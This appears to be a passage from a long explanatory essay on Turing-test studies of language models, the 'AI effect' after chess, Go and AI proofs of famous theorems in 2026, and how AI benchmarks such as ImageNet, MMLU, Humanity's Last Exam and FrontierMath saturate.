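Temtsin and colleagues conclude that claims of a pass are premature, and suggest that short time limits may explain them. Judges in the computer game took 14 minutes on average, and very few games of either kind ended within five. But the models still passed in the longer San Diego games, which lasted about as long. LLaMa-3.1, the one language model that Prolific judges met in both of Jones and Bergen's versions, fell from 65 percent at five minutes to 56 percent at fifteen. More time may help judges, although samples of this size could produce such a drop by chance. In the Canterbury games, duration did not predict whether a judge was right.

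The choice of model probably matters more. Temtsin and colleagues used GPT-4-Turbo, which OpenAI released in 2023, well before GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. They call it representative of today's most advanced models, but it no longer was when they revised their paper in August 2026. In the San Diego study, the somewhat newer GPT-4o did no better than ELIZA when it had no persona.

The prompts also differed. The Canterbury prompt asked for formal language in at most two sentences, with frequent grammatical errors, while the San Diego persona used slang. Changing the prompt moved GPT-4.5 from 36 to 73 percent, so a poor prompt could account for much of the gap. The Canterbury prompt also told the model to wait before answering, which a language model can't do by itself. Jones and Bergen's chat program added a pause. If the Canterbury program did not, the replies may have come suspiciously fast.

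The judges may also have differed. People who have rehearsed for a single supervised game may try harder than people paid to play eight rounds at home. Undergraduates in San Diego were better judges than the Prolific workers, perhaps because they could ask their fellow students about campus life.

The two results can therefore both be correct, since one study tested an old model with a stiff prompt and the other tested newer models with a prompt chosen because it worked. The Canterbury study's most useful figure is the one for men imitating women, which the San Diego study lacked. GPT-4.5's 73 percent and GPT-5's 59 percent are both above the men's 57 percent, so these models would seem to pass by Turing's own criterion too. But the men's figure comes from 37 games with different judges in another country. A better experiment would test a recent model, with the San Diego persona, in the Canterbury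 setup.

### Imitating one particular person

A machine can pass more easily as a stranger, because a stranger in a chat window could be almost anyone. *Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026) sets a harder task, the Personal Imitation Game, in which the judge knows a person and has to tell that person from an impersonator. The researchers built the machine impersonator around a language model and gave it access to ten years of one author's private messages. Twenty of that author's friends and colleagues acted as judges.

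The judges picked the author over the system in 13 of 20 rounds. When the system played against a friend who was also pretending to be the author, they picked the system in 7 of 10 rounds. Neither result differs reliably from guessing, but there were too few rounds to conclude much from that. Judges who are right anywhere from 43 to 82 percent of the time could plausibly score 13 out of 20.

The rules also made the impersonators harder to detect. Everyone had to discuss a set topic, such as how to get a baby elephant down from the roof of a skyscraper. The designers wanted to rule out questions like "What did I give you for your birthday last year?", which friends would presumably ask if they suspected something.

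### Why the pass changed few minds

A pass on the San Diego terms shows that a machine can pass for a person in a short typed conversation with a stranger who has been warned that they might be talking to a machine. This matters for fraud and for anyone who makes friends online. It also disproves the belief, common in earlier decades, that only a machine with a human body and upbringing could do this.

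The test has poor construct validity as a measure of intelligence. Jones and Bergen themselves suggest that it measures humanlikeness. In 1950 intelligence and humanlikeness were hard to separate, because no machine could hold a conversation and the most obvious sign of a machine would have been its lack of intelligence. Now a machine can also reveal itself by knowing too much. Playing a shy teenager raised GPT-4.5's score but presumably didn't make it more intelligent.

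According to Rapaport (2026), some people accept that language models have passed Turing's test and conclude that the models show signs of thinking, others accept that the models have passed but deny that they think, and still others deny that they have passed. Rapaport sides with Turing and holds that what intelligence "really is" matters less than whether we consider a model intelligent.

People could hold most of these views without looking at the new data. Anyone persuaded by Searle or Block had decided decades earlier that conversation alone could never be enough. Those who shared Dennett's confidence in the test could fairly say that it required a long, suspicious interrogation, not a few minutes of small talk. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science maintains that no reported test has followed Turing's specifications, though Turing left so many details open that no version could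 satisfy everyone.

The AI effect, the tendency to stop regarding a task as a sign of intelligence once a machine can do it, may have played a part as well. But by 2025 people had also been using chatbots openly for more than two years, and knew from experience what the programs did well and where they failed. They could learn little more from a game in which the machine hides what it can do. According to Communications of the ACM, participants at a London meeting in October 2025 to mark the paper's seventy-fifth anniversary agreed that it was time to retire the test.

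## When machines mastered chess and Go, why did people stop counting these as signs of intelligence?

Computers beat the best human players at chess and Go long before a language model passed for a person in San Diego. Those victories also changed few minds about whether machines were intelligent, although some of AI's founders had expected a chess champion to settle much of that question.

### What people expected of a chess champion

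Computer scientists liked chess partly because it has exact rules and a clear goal, and is neither trivial nor hopelessly difficult. The American mathematician Claude Shannon listed these advantages in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, which he presented in 1949 and published the next year. He added that people generally thought skilful chess required thinking, so a good chess machine would force them either to admit that thinking could be mechanised or to narrow their definition of it.

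Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon, who wrote one of the first chess programs, said in a 1958 paper that anyone who devised a successful chess machine would seem to have reached "the core of human intellectual endeavor". The same year, Simon and Newell predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, unless the rules barred it. According to AGIRecord, a website that collects predictions about AI, the strongest programs of 1968 were still well below master level.

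In his 1979 book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter guessed that a program able to beat anyone at chess would have to be generally intelligent. It might even turn down a game, saying, "I'm bored with chess. Let's talk about poetry." The computer scientist Ernest Davis recalls in *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach* that this seemed far-fetched even in 1979, though he admits that hindsight may be deceiving him. So some people in the field may never have accepted chess as a measure of intelligence.

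### How Deep Blue and AlphaGo won

IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3½ points to 2½ in May 1997. The Dish's *An Architect of A.I* (2013) quotes a description of how it played. For each legal move, the program considered the opponent's replies, its own replies to those, and so on for six or more steps. A formula called an evaluation function scored each resulting position, and the program chose the move that led to the best score.

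A typical chess position allows about 35 moves, so looking six steps ahead means examining 35⁶, or about 1.8 billion, positions. Deep Blue could evaluate up to 330 million positions a second, so it could examine them all in less than six seconds. Eight steps would take nearly two hours, so chess programs also skip lines of play that cannot affect the choice of move. Kasparov could evaluate only a few dozen positions before he had to decide.

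This method did not work well for Go, which allows about 250 moves in a typical position. Looking six steps ahead would have taken a machine with Deep Blue's speed more than eight days. No one could write a good evaluation function either, because Go stones are all alike and their value depends on the pattern they form. Google DeepMind's AlphaGo learned to judge positions instead. Its developers trained one neural network on about 30 million positions to predict the moves of strong human players, then improved it by having it play against versions of itself. They trained a second network to estimate who would win from a given position. During a game, the first network narrowed the search to promising moves and the second helped score the resulting positions.

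AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol by four games to one in March 2016. Its 37th move in the second game astonished the commentators, and the program had estimated about a one in 10,000 chance that a human would play it.

Neither Deep Blue nor AlphaGo could do anything outside its game. Deep Blue could not have played draughts without extensive new engineering, and both programs needed a person to make their moves on the board. Mitchell (2021), in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, adds that AlphaGo had no human-like idea of what a "game" or "winning" is. DeepMind's later AlphaZero learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi by a single method, without any human games to copy. But it needed a separately trained network for each game, so its skill at chess did not help it play Go.

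### The AI effect

Chess is a standard example of the AI effect. *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy* (2025) traces a closely related idea to Turing's 1948 report. Turing wrote that people have "little temptation to imagine intelligence" in a machine if they can explain and predict its behaviour. Experts would therefore be the least tempted.

The computer scientist Larry Tesler is usually credited with saying that AI is whatever hasn't been done yet. Pamela McCorduck, a historian of the field, described an "odd paradox" in which other fields absorb AI's successes and leave AI researchers with the problems they haven't solved. Software that reads printed text, for instance, once a central problem in AI, is now an ordinary office product. The roboticist Rodney Brooks observed in 2002 that once people understand how a system works, they call it just a computation. According to Scientific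 American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence*, Hofstadter has argued that people downgrade each newly automated skill to a mechanical one to keep humans distinct.

McCorduck, Brooks and Hofstadter give different explanations. McCorduck's is mostly about which field gets the credit. Brooks describes a real habit, but it rests on a bad argument, because the brain presumably works by some mechanism too, and explaining that mechanism completely would not show that people are unintelligent. If Hofstadter is right, people are protecting their pride. But people could also have had good reasons to stop counting chess as a sign of intelligence. They might have learned that a narrow method is enough to win, or that a machine can have one ability without the others that accompany it in people.

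### Do people downgrade what machines can do?

Psychologists have looked for the motive Hofstadter described. Erik Santoro and Benoît Monin, then both at Stanford University, noticed that people talking about AlphaGo's victories often sounded defensive and turned to what AI still couldn't do. Simmons (2023) describes their study in *In an Age of Ubiquitous AI*. They listed twenty human attributes, ten that AI arguably shares, such as using logic and remembering things, and ten that seemed distinctively human, such as having a sense of humour or feeling love. In a survey of 200 people, most roughly agreed with this division.

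About 800 other people then read an article about either the AI revolution or the remarkable features of trees, and rated how essential each attribute was to being human. Those who read about AI gave higher ratings to the distinctively human attributes. But they did not give lower ratings to logic, language or the other shared attributes, although Santoro and Monin had predicted they would. Santoro and Monin report this pattern from four experiments with nearly 5,000 people, who all took part before ChatGPT made language models familiar.

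This only partly supports Hofstadter. Reading about AI did make people place more value on whatever machines seemed to lack. But giving up chess as a sign of intelligence means downgrading a skill, and these people did not downgrade any. They were also rating what makes someone human, rather than what makes something intelligent.

Studies of art come a little closer to showing a bias. *Bias against AI art can enhance perceptions of human creativity* reports experiments in which people saw the same piece labelled either "human-made" or "AI-made". *Bias against AI art can enhance perceptions of human creativity* found that they rated it lower with the AI label, particularly for skill and monetary value, although the difference shrank when they did not have to compare human and AI work directly. The piece was identical, so they could not have learned anything new about what it takes to make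 one. (Price is a poor test of bias, however, since a perfect forgery is also worth less than the original.)

*Moving the Goal Posts* examines whether AI art changes how people judge human art. In a preregistered experiment, compared with people who had seen only human work, participants who rated an AI-made sculpture before a human-made one then gave more weight to criteria that apply less well to AI. Contributors to Reddit's art forums and reviewers on the website Artnet shifted in the same direction after ChatGPT came out, though much else changed over that period too.

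So people seem inclined to defend the idea that humans are distinctive, at least when they judge art and human nature. That doesn't show they were wrong to stop counting chess as a sign of intelligence, because someone with a motive for believing something may also have good reasons to believe it.

### How much is a win worth?

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, makes it possible to say exactly what people learned from Deep Blue. Let *I* mean that a machine is generally intelligent, and suppose that the machine passes some test:

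P(*I* | pass) = P(pass | *I*) × P(*I*) / [P(pass | *I*) × P(*I*) + P(pass | not *I*) × P(not *I*)]

P(*I*) is the prior probability that the machine is intelligent, before anyone sees the result. P(pass | *I*) is the probability that an intelligent machine would pass, and P(pass | not *I*) is the probability that an unintelligent one would.

In an invented example, 100 of 1,000 machines are intelligent. An intelligent machine has a 0.9 chance of beating the world chess champion, and an unintelligent one has a 0.05 chance. So 90 intelligent machines and 45 unintelligent ones win. A winner therefore has a 90 in 135 chance of being intelligent, or about 0.67, up from a prior of 0.1, which makes chess a good test.

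If engineers then discover that fast search and a decent evaluation function are enough to win, an unintelligent machine's chance of winning might rise from 0.05 to 0.8. There are still 90 intelligent winners, but now there are also 720 unintelligent ones. A winner's chance of being intelligent is then 90 in 810, or about 0.11, barely above the 0.1 it had before it played. Losing also tells us less, because a loss now lowers the probability from 0.1 to only about 0.05, compared with about 0.01 before.

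People stopped counting chess as a sign of intelligence because they learned that it can be won without general intelligence, even though a machine may play exactly the same winning moves as a person. Hofstadter changed his mind for this reason. In 1996, after Deep Blue had won its first game against Kasparov, he told the New York Times that he used to think chess required thought and now realised it didn't. Kasparov might still be a deep thinker, he said, but a machine could win without deep thinking, as an aeroplane flies without flapping its wings.

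*AI Evaluation* (2014) describes the AI effect similarly: tasks often stop counting as AI problems once someone solves them "without full-fledged intelligence". Deep Blue's engineers knew what was in it, so nobody needed Bayes' rule to judge it. The calculation is more useful for a machine whose workings are obscure. If an unfamiliar program beat the world champion today, its victory would be almost no evidence that it could do anything else.

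Hofstadter also complained that Deep Blue's victory revealed nothing about how people play. "Deep Blue plays very good chess—so what?" he asks in a profile quoted by Longreads' *The Man Who Would Teach Machines to Think*. Someone who wanted chess programs to explain the human mind could be disappointed by Deep Blue even if it was intelligent in its own way. John McCarthy, who named artificial intelligence, was interested in chess for a similar reason. The Chessprogramming wiki's *Artificial Intelligence* quotes him on a comparison between chess and the fruit fly, which geneticists breed to study inheritance. McCarthy thought chess requires "certain intellectual mechanisms and not others", and he later complained that programmers had behaved like geneticists who spent their time breeding flies to win races.

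### When abilities come apart

AlphaGo is harder to dismiss as a narrow trick, because it learned to judge positions from examples, somewhat as people do, and found moves that experts admired. Someone could accept that it had excellent judgment in Go and still deny that it was intelligent, because its judgment did not extend to other tasks.

Pocket calculators raised the same problem with arithmetic. A person who plays Go as well as Lee Sedol can also follow a conversation and notice that an opponent is upset, but mostly because nearly every adult can. Even among people, chess skill only weakly predicts other abilities. A 2016 meta-analysis by Alexander Burgoyne and colleagues found a correlation of just 0.24 between chess skill and fluid reasoning.

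*Foundations of Intelligence in Natural and Artificial Systems* (2021) summarises a similar argument by Mitchell. If a chess computer's intelligence lay on the same scale as a person's, it would be hard to explain why computers beat grandmasters while young children beat computers at common sense. Language models now answer many of the common-sense questions that researchers used in 2021, so the example is already dated. But Mitchell's warning about inferring one ability from another doesn't depend on which abilities machines currently lack.

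### Can this reasoning excuse any retreat?

A defender of the machines can fairly object that this is too convenient. The theologian Paolo Benanti, in *Our crisis in the face of the thinking machine paradox*, accuses people of setting milestones for AI and then, once a machine reaches them, "retroactively deciding that they were never true yardsticks". Every machine passes a test by some method, so a critic can always call the method narrow, raise 0.05 to 0.8 and dismiss the result. Many people gave up on Turing's test at about the time GPT-4.5 passed a version of it in 2025, and someone determined to deny that machines are intelligent could do the same each time a machine passes a test.

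Bayes' rule can't prevent this, because the 0.8 has to come from outside the rule. For chess, there was good evidence that the method was narrow. Engineers could describe it in a paragraph, and anyone could check that it did nothing except play chess. But a critic who calls a method narrow only because a machine used it is arguing in a circle.

Critics who stop counting chess as a sign of intelligence can also be judged by what they propose next. In *Summits and Goalposts*, the blogger gus1365199 borrows a distinction from the philosopher of science Imre Lakatos, between revising a theory in a way that predicts something new and revising it only to fit what is already known. When Uranus strayed from the path that Newton's theory predicted, astronomers proposed an unseen planet and calculated where it should be, and Johann Galle found Neptune there. Astronomers who believed that the planets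 circled the Earth kept adding smaller circles to their model, which accounted for existing observations but predicted nothing new. A critic who drops chess can likewise offer another test and say in advance what passing it would mean, as Chollet's puzzle tests do. Only denying, after each success, that the machine is intelligent is like adding circles, because it predicts nothing.

Critics should judge people and machines by the same standards. Monin noticed that critics called each advance in AI "just mimicry and pattern matching", although people also learn by imitation and use plenty of shortcuts. If many ordinary adults would not meet a critic's new criterion for intelligence, the critic probably chose it to exclude machines.

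Critics as a group sometimes appear to move the goalposts when no individual critic has. Hofstadter trusted chess as a test of intelligence and admitted his mistake, while Davis recalls doubting the prediction all along. Someone who remembers only what Hofstadter said in 1979 and what Davis said later could easily conclude that "the critics" had changed their standard.

### The proofs of autumn 2026

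Proving a famous theorem long seemed a much safer test of intelligence than winning a game. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier-Stokes problem, which concerns the equations that describe how fluids flow. The problem is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, and the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for each in 2000. On 20 November, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced a stronger result on the same problem. Williams (2026) writes in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that this would have been huge news if Alpöge had not announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis on the same day.

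The Riemann hypothesis, posed in 1859, implies a strict limit on how far the prime numbers stray from their expected distribution. Alpöge proved it with an unreleased version of Anthropic's Claude and published the proof as about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, reports that the proof had passed the checks by the next day. Mathematicians ran several independent checking programs and confirmed that the code stated the hypothesis correctly and did not exploit a flaw in the software. Yates compares the event to AlphaGo's 37th move.

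The night before the announcement, someone at a dinner asked the computer scientist Scott Aaronson whether an AI proof was still several years away. In the title *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, Aaronson (2026) was mocking "stochastic parrots", a phrase from 2021 that belittles language models as machines for repeating text. Many readers missed the joke and scolded him for using the phrase.

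Mathematicians had begun to argue about the value of such proofs ten weeks earlier. On 11 September, three days after OpenAI's announcement, Tao (2026) and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, the highest prize in mathematics, published the declaration *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accepted that language models can now solve major open problems in many areas, but wrote that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding. They said AI companies were harming mathematics by using its problems as a benchmark. In the past, they wrote, solving a famous problem had been "a certain sign of new insights and interesting methods".

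The medallists' declaration defends the purpose of their subject. It doesn't address whether machines are intelligent, so it isn't a simple case of the AI effect. But the medallists did stop treating a solved problem as a reliable sign of something deeper, and one can ask whether they had a good reason.

Some of the timing looks like self-protection. Howlett (2026), in *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion*, notes that Tao had appeared in a promotional video for OpenAI a few months before. Universities have judged mathematicians by their output for decades, and M. Levent Doğan, a researcher in Munich, finds it strange to blame machines for becoming extraordinarily efficient at producing it (*Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"*, Proofs and Prompts, 2026).

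But mathematicians valued understanding as a goal before September. Collas (2026), in *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI*, traces this goal to William Thurston, who won the Fields Medal in 1982 and preferred to ask how mathematicians advance human understanding rather than how they prove theorems. In June 2026, Harris (2026), in *Protecting the Values of Mathematics as It Adapts to AI*, also called human understanding the primary goal. Gowers (2026), in *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter*, says that some mathematicians want understanding mainly to solve problems, and that he described this range of attitudes in an essay 25 years ago. The medallists therefore presented an old and respectable opinion as one that all mathematicians share.

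Gowers's experience suggests that theorem proving partly resembles chess, where a narrow method turned out to be enough. His group at Cambridge had been trying to get computers to prove theorems by studying how people do it, and language models now prove them without any of the group's insights. *Two responses*, by Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind, argues that if machines with enough computing power can solve celebrated problems, we have learned something about the problems. But a method can differ from human methods without being narrow. Claude can also write software and discuss poetry, which Deep Blue could not. In the terms of Bayes' rule, nobody has shown that a machine without broad reasoning ability would have a 0.8 chance of proving the Riemann hypothesis, so a proof would still be strong evidence of that ability.

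The separation of abilities fits the medallists' case best. A person who proved the Riemann hypothesis could probably explain at a blackboard why it is true. *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (Romero, 2026) reports that Alpöge's attempt at a readable version ran past 250,000 pages, and that Alpöge called it an "unreadable travesty of slop". Mathematicians know that the hypothesis is true but do not yet know why. The proof came after the declaration and supports it better than anything the medallists could have cited in September. Still, the code may contain ideas that nobody has extracted, and a second proof may not be as long or ugly as the first.

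Rules written in advance have also left questions open. The Clay Mathematics Institute's prize rules are a quarter of a century old, and its president, Martin Bridson, says they date from a "pre-AI era". Forshaw (2026) reported in *What does AI's proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?* on 4 December that the institute had not decided whether to pay the prize.

The medallists did say, however, that a solution should ideally lead, eventually, to a textbook account that any graduate student can study. This criterion is fairly clear, and a machine could meet it. If an AI system writes such a book about the Riemann hypothesis and students learn from it why the hypothesis is true, Benanti's complaint will fairly apply to anyone who then says that textbooks were only a proxy too.

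## How do benchmarks work, and how fast do they stop telling systems apart?

Researchers who want to know whether this month's program is better than last month's need a test that they can repeat easily and that their rivals will accept. A chess match compares one machine with one champion, and the Riemann hypothesis can be proved for the first time only once. Since the 1980s, researchers have mostly used benchmarks instead.

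### Why researchers began to share tests

In 1969 John Pierce, an engineer at Bell Labs, complained that most people working on speech recognition behaved "like mad inventors or untrustworthy engineers". Each group tested its program on its own recordings and announced its own success, so nobody could compare the results. In the 1980s DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, gave the groups it funded the same recordings to train on. A government laboratory then scored every system on different recordings. Researchers in translation, document search and handwriting recognition set up similar tests.

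An organiser collects items with agreed answers, publishes most of them for training and holds back the answers to the rest. Teams submit their systems' answers, a program marks them, and a public leaderboard ranks the teams. An unknown group can beat a famous one, and a funder can judge the results without relying on the teams' own claims. But every team works to raise the same score, so anything the score doesn't measure gets less attention.

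ImageNet is the best-known successful benchmark. Fei-Fei Li and colleagues published this collection of labelled photographs in 2009, and a yearly contest began in 2010 with 1,000 categories. A system made five guesses per photograph and counted as right if one of them matched the label. The first winner was wrong about 28 percent of the time. In 2012 a neural network from the University of Toronto, later called AlexNet, cut the error rate to 15 percent, while the runner-up's was 26 percent. Neural networks had been out of fashion, but a gap that large on a widely accepted test persuaded most competitors to switch to them within about two years.

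In 2015, systems beat the human error rate of 5.1 percent. That figure came from one researcher, Andrej Karpathy, who had practised on 500 photographs before labelling 1,500. A second person, who had practised less, was wrong 12 percent of the time. The organisers ended the contest in 2017, when the winning system's error rate was just over 2 percent.

### Tests of language

In 2011 the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed replacing Turing's test with pairs of sentences like the one about the city council and the demonstrators. He called them Winograd schemas. In one, the machine reads "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big" and has to say what is too big. If "big" becomes "small", the answer changes from the trophy to the suitcase. The machine does not have to deceive anyone, and marking the answers needs no judge.

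People get about 92 percent of Winograd schemas right. At a contest in 2016, the best program got 58 percent, not far above guessing. By 2019, several language models had passed 90 percent after extra training on similar sentences. Levesque had expected that solving the schemas would require common sense, but the successful models still made mistakes about everyday situations that few adults would make.

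GLUE, released in April 2018, averaged a system's scores on nine language tasks, such as judging whether two questions mean the same thing. The best system in the original paper scored about 70. A later study put the human score at 87, and a language model had beaten that by July 2019. Many of GLUE's creators had already released a harder replacement, SuperGLUE, which included Winograd schemas as one of its tasks. In January 2021, systems from Microsoft and Google passed SuperGLUE's human score of 90, which Declerck and colleagues later criticised.

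MMLU, which Dan Hendrycks and colleagues released in September 2020, has nearly 16,000 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, including law, medicine and school mathematics. Each question has four options, so guessing scores 25 percent. The largest version of GPT-3 scored 44 percent, and Hendrycks and colleagues estimated that experts answering in their own subjects would score about 90. Google reported 90 percent for its Gemini Ultra model in December 2023, and within a year the leading models all scored close to that. A later audit estimated that about 6.5 percent of the questions contained errors, so scores had little room left to rise. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of a model released in September 2026, does not include MMLU among its academic scores.

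| Benchmark | Launch | Early machine score | Human score | Machines reach it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet contest | 2010 | 72% | 95% | 2015 |
| Winograd schemas | 2011 | 58% (2016) | 92% | 2019 (just over 90%) |
| GLUE | April 2018 | 70 | 87 | mid-2019 |
| SuperGLUE | May 2019 | 71 | 90 | January 2021 |
| MMLU | September 2020 | 44% | 90% (estimate) | December 2023 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | January 2025 | 8% | about 90%, own field only | 65% by September 2026 |
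| FrontierMath Tier 4 | July 2025 | about 5% | none | 98% in September 2026 |

The table gives only weak support to the common claim that benchmarks stop telling systems apart sooner and sooner, because MMLU lasted more than twice as long as GLUE. Early scores have fallen more clearly, from 72 percent to single digits, and test makers caused much of that drop on purpose.

### Choosing questions that models fail

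Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) introduced *Humanity's Last Exam*, which they hoped would stay hard after MMLU had become easy. Nearly 1,000 specialists contributed questions. One is about how many paired tendons a particular hummingbird bone supports, and another requires translating an ancient script on a Roman tombstone. The organisers first tried each question on leading models and rejected it if a model answered correctly (Riemer and Peter, 2026, *AI is failing 'Humanity's Last Exam'*).

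GPT-4o therefore scored 2.7 percent and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 4.1 percent when the exam came out. These scores mostly reflect how the questions were selected, though some newspapers treated them as the distance between machines and experts. Contributors made more than 70,000 attempts to stump the models, and only about 13,000 succeeded. These figures are rough because some attempts reworded the same question. Still, the models would have scored far above 3 percent on the questions that experts first thought of.

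The selection also makes later progress look faster. Suppose experts write 1,000 questions and today's best model answers 800 correctly. The organisers keep only the 200 it failed for the exam, so it starts near zero. Its successor answers the same 800 and 50 more, a gain of five percentage points on the original questions, but it scores 50 out of 200, or 25 percent, on the exam. Someone who saw only the exam scores could mistake this for a jump from almost no expert knowledge to a quarter of it.

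Chance adds to the effect. A model often answers the same question correctly on one try and wrongly on the next. Suppose it gets each of 40 borderline questions right half the time. Removing the ones it answers correctly in a single trial would leave about 20 in the exam, and the unchanged model would then get about ten of those right. The early scores on Humanity's Last Exam may be partly luck of this kind, so a rise from 3 to 5 percent would mean very little.

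A model that the organisers used for the selection is also at a disadvantage against an equally good one that they didn't use, because they removed questions that the first model had answered correctly without doing the same for the second. Selecting in this way is still reasonable, because a question that every system answers correctly cannot show which system is better. Binet, too, kept only the tasks that had proved useful in trials. But a model's score on the selected questions does not measure how much of experts' knowledge it has.

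Scores on the exam did rise quickly. Fortune (2025) reported in February that OpenAI's deep research, an agent that searches the web, had reached 26.6 percent, compared with about 9 percent for the previous leaders. According to Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam*, the organisers later looked for questions that a model could answer only with a search tool. They removed any that a web search would easily solve, along with known errors, and settled on 2,500 questions. These revisions hardly changed models' scores.

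The exam's makers had thought it plausible that a model would pass 50 percent by the end of 2025, but the record in February 2026 was still 48.4 percent, according to Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam*. In September, OpenAI listed 57.2 percent for its own GPT-6 Astra and 65.0 percent for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. Both models could use tools, so their scores are not strictly comparable with those of models without tools. Human experts score around 90 percent in their own fields, but no single person would come near that on the whole exam.

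Riemer and Peter argue that the rise only shows that models have become better at the kinds of questions in the exam, which developers treat as a target. Developers do compete for the top of leaderboards, but the exam's closed questions come from dozens of academic fields, and a model that answers far more of them has presumably gained knowledge that is useful elsewhere. Riemer and Peter make a stronger point when they note that 41 percent of the exam is mathematics, so its scores are little help to an office manager deciding which model to buy.

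### From 5 to 98 percent in fourteen months

FrontierMath was an attempt to write math problems that would stay hard for AI. Epoch AI, a research institute, released it in November 2024 with funding from OpenAI and contributions from more than 60 mathematicians. The problems were new and unpublished, and leading models solved fewer than 2 percent of them. Terence Tao thought AI might not be able to solve the hardest ones for several years.

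Reasoning models improved sooner than that, so in July 2025 Epoch added Tier 4, which has 50 research-level problems. Each author did a few weeks of research in their own specialty and condensed the result into a question whose answer a computer could check. Scientific American reported that at one meeting for the project, mathematicians could earn $7,500 for each problem that OpenAI's o4-mini failed. The best score at launch was about 5 percent. According to *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology news outlet 量子位, models had solved three of the problems between them, but only by relying on correct assumptions that they had not properly justified. Epoch said on its website that AI might not solve some of the problems for decades.

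With so few problems, small differences in score mean little. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5 Pro solved six of 48 problems, or 13 percent, in each of two runs. It solved eight different problems across the two runs, so it could have scored a few points higher or lower in either one by luck.

Early in 2026, GPT-5.4 Pro solved 38 percent of a set of 48 FrontierMath problems. OpenAI had exclusive access to 28 of the problems and their solutions, which gave outsiders reason to suspect cheating. However, Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that the model solved 25 percent of the problems OpenAI could see and 55 percent of those it could not. The groups are small, but cheating would produce the opposite pattern.

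The answers turned out to be a bigger problem. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of FrontierMath's problems. After mathematicians checked them, *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* put the share of faulty problems at 42 percent across all four tiers. In Tier 4, Epoch corrected 12 problems and removed seven. If correct solutions to those 19 earned no credit, a perfect mathematician would have scored only 62 percent on the original 50 problems.

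On the corrected version, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 83.0 percent and GPT-6 Astra 97.6 percent. Two of the 43 remaining problems are public and don't count towards the score, so 97.6 percent is 40 out of 41. Better marking explains part of the rise from 5 percent in fourteen months, but most of it must be real, since the errors could have hidden correct answers to at most 19 problems.

Astra also solved the last problem that no model had solved. 量子位 reports that Jay Pantone, the mathematician who wrote the problem, said earlier models had looked for numerical shortcuts, but Astra's solution was quite close to his own. Epoch then declared Tier 4 saturated.

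### A formula for saturation

Whether a benchmark is "saturated" is usually an informal judgment, but Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) tried to define the term exactly in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*. They call a benchmark saturated if its scores no longer reliably distinguish the best models and those models are close to the highest score that seems achievable. If only the first condition holds, they call it stagnated. Their definition doesn't use human performance, because models can match people and still differ clearly from one another.

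Their saturation index compares the gap between the best and fifth-best scores with the gap that chance could produce:

*SE* = √[ *s₁*(1 − *s₁*)/*m* + *s₅*(1 − *s₅*)/*m* ]

index = exp[ −((*s₁* − *s₅*) / *SE*)² ]

Here *s₁* and *s₅* are the best and fifth-best scores as fractions, and *SE* is the standard error of the difference between them, roughly the gap that chance alone would typically produce. The effective test size, *m*, is the square root of the number of questions. The index is 1 if the two scores are equal and approaches 0 as the gap between them grows.

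If a benchmark has 10,000 questions, a best score of 0.92 and a fifth-best score of 0.90, its effective size is 100, and the standard error of the gap between the two scores is √(0.000736 + 0.0009), or about 0.040. The gap of 0.02 is about half a standard error, and the index is exp(−0.24), or 0.78. Akhtar and colleagues count an index of 0.7 or more as high saturation and 0.9 or more as very high. If the fifth-best model scores 0.80 instead, the gap is about two and a half standard errors and the index drops to 0.002.

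Using the square root of the test size makes a large difference. With the full 10,000 questions in the formula, the standard error would be 0.004, and the two-point gap would be five times that, well beyond the usual threshold for statistical significance. Akhtar and colleagues shrink the test size because their benchmarks range from a few dozen questions to several hundred thousand, and the largest would otherwise dominate. Another argument for shrinking it is that a change in the wording of the instructions can move a score by a point or two, however many questions there are. But the results depend on this choice. When they used the full size instead, only 18 percent of the benchmarks stayed in the same band out of five, though the ranking of benchmarks changed much less.

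### What 60 benchmarks show

Akhtar and colleagues reviewed 61 reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Alibaba and other major developers published between 2022 and November 2025. They selected the text benchmarks that appeared in at least five reports and had usable leaderboards, then added others to fill gaps, for a total of 60. Of these, 29 had high or very high saturation, including 14 in the very high band. Because the bands depend so much on the square root, "nearly half" is a safer summary than the exact count.

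Age and test size were the most consistent predictors of saturation. Among benchmarks less than two years old, 43 percent were saturated, compared with 55 percent of those more than five years old. That difference is not statistically significant on its own, but age still mattered in a model that accounted for other properties. Akhtar and colleagues suggest that developers gradually adapt their systems to a test that does not change. A benchmark's popularity, measured by citations, made no clear difference once age was taken into account.

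Test size is part of the index's formula, so its effect is less of a discovery than it seems. If the two scores stay at 0.92 and 0.90, the index is 0.98 for a test of 100 questions, 0.78 for 10,000 and 0.09 for a million. The advice to use many questions is still sound, because a small test can't reliably separate two similar models.

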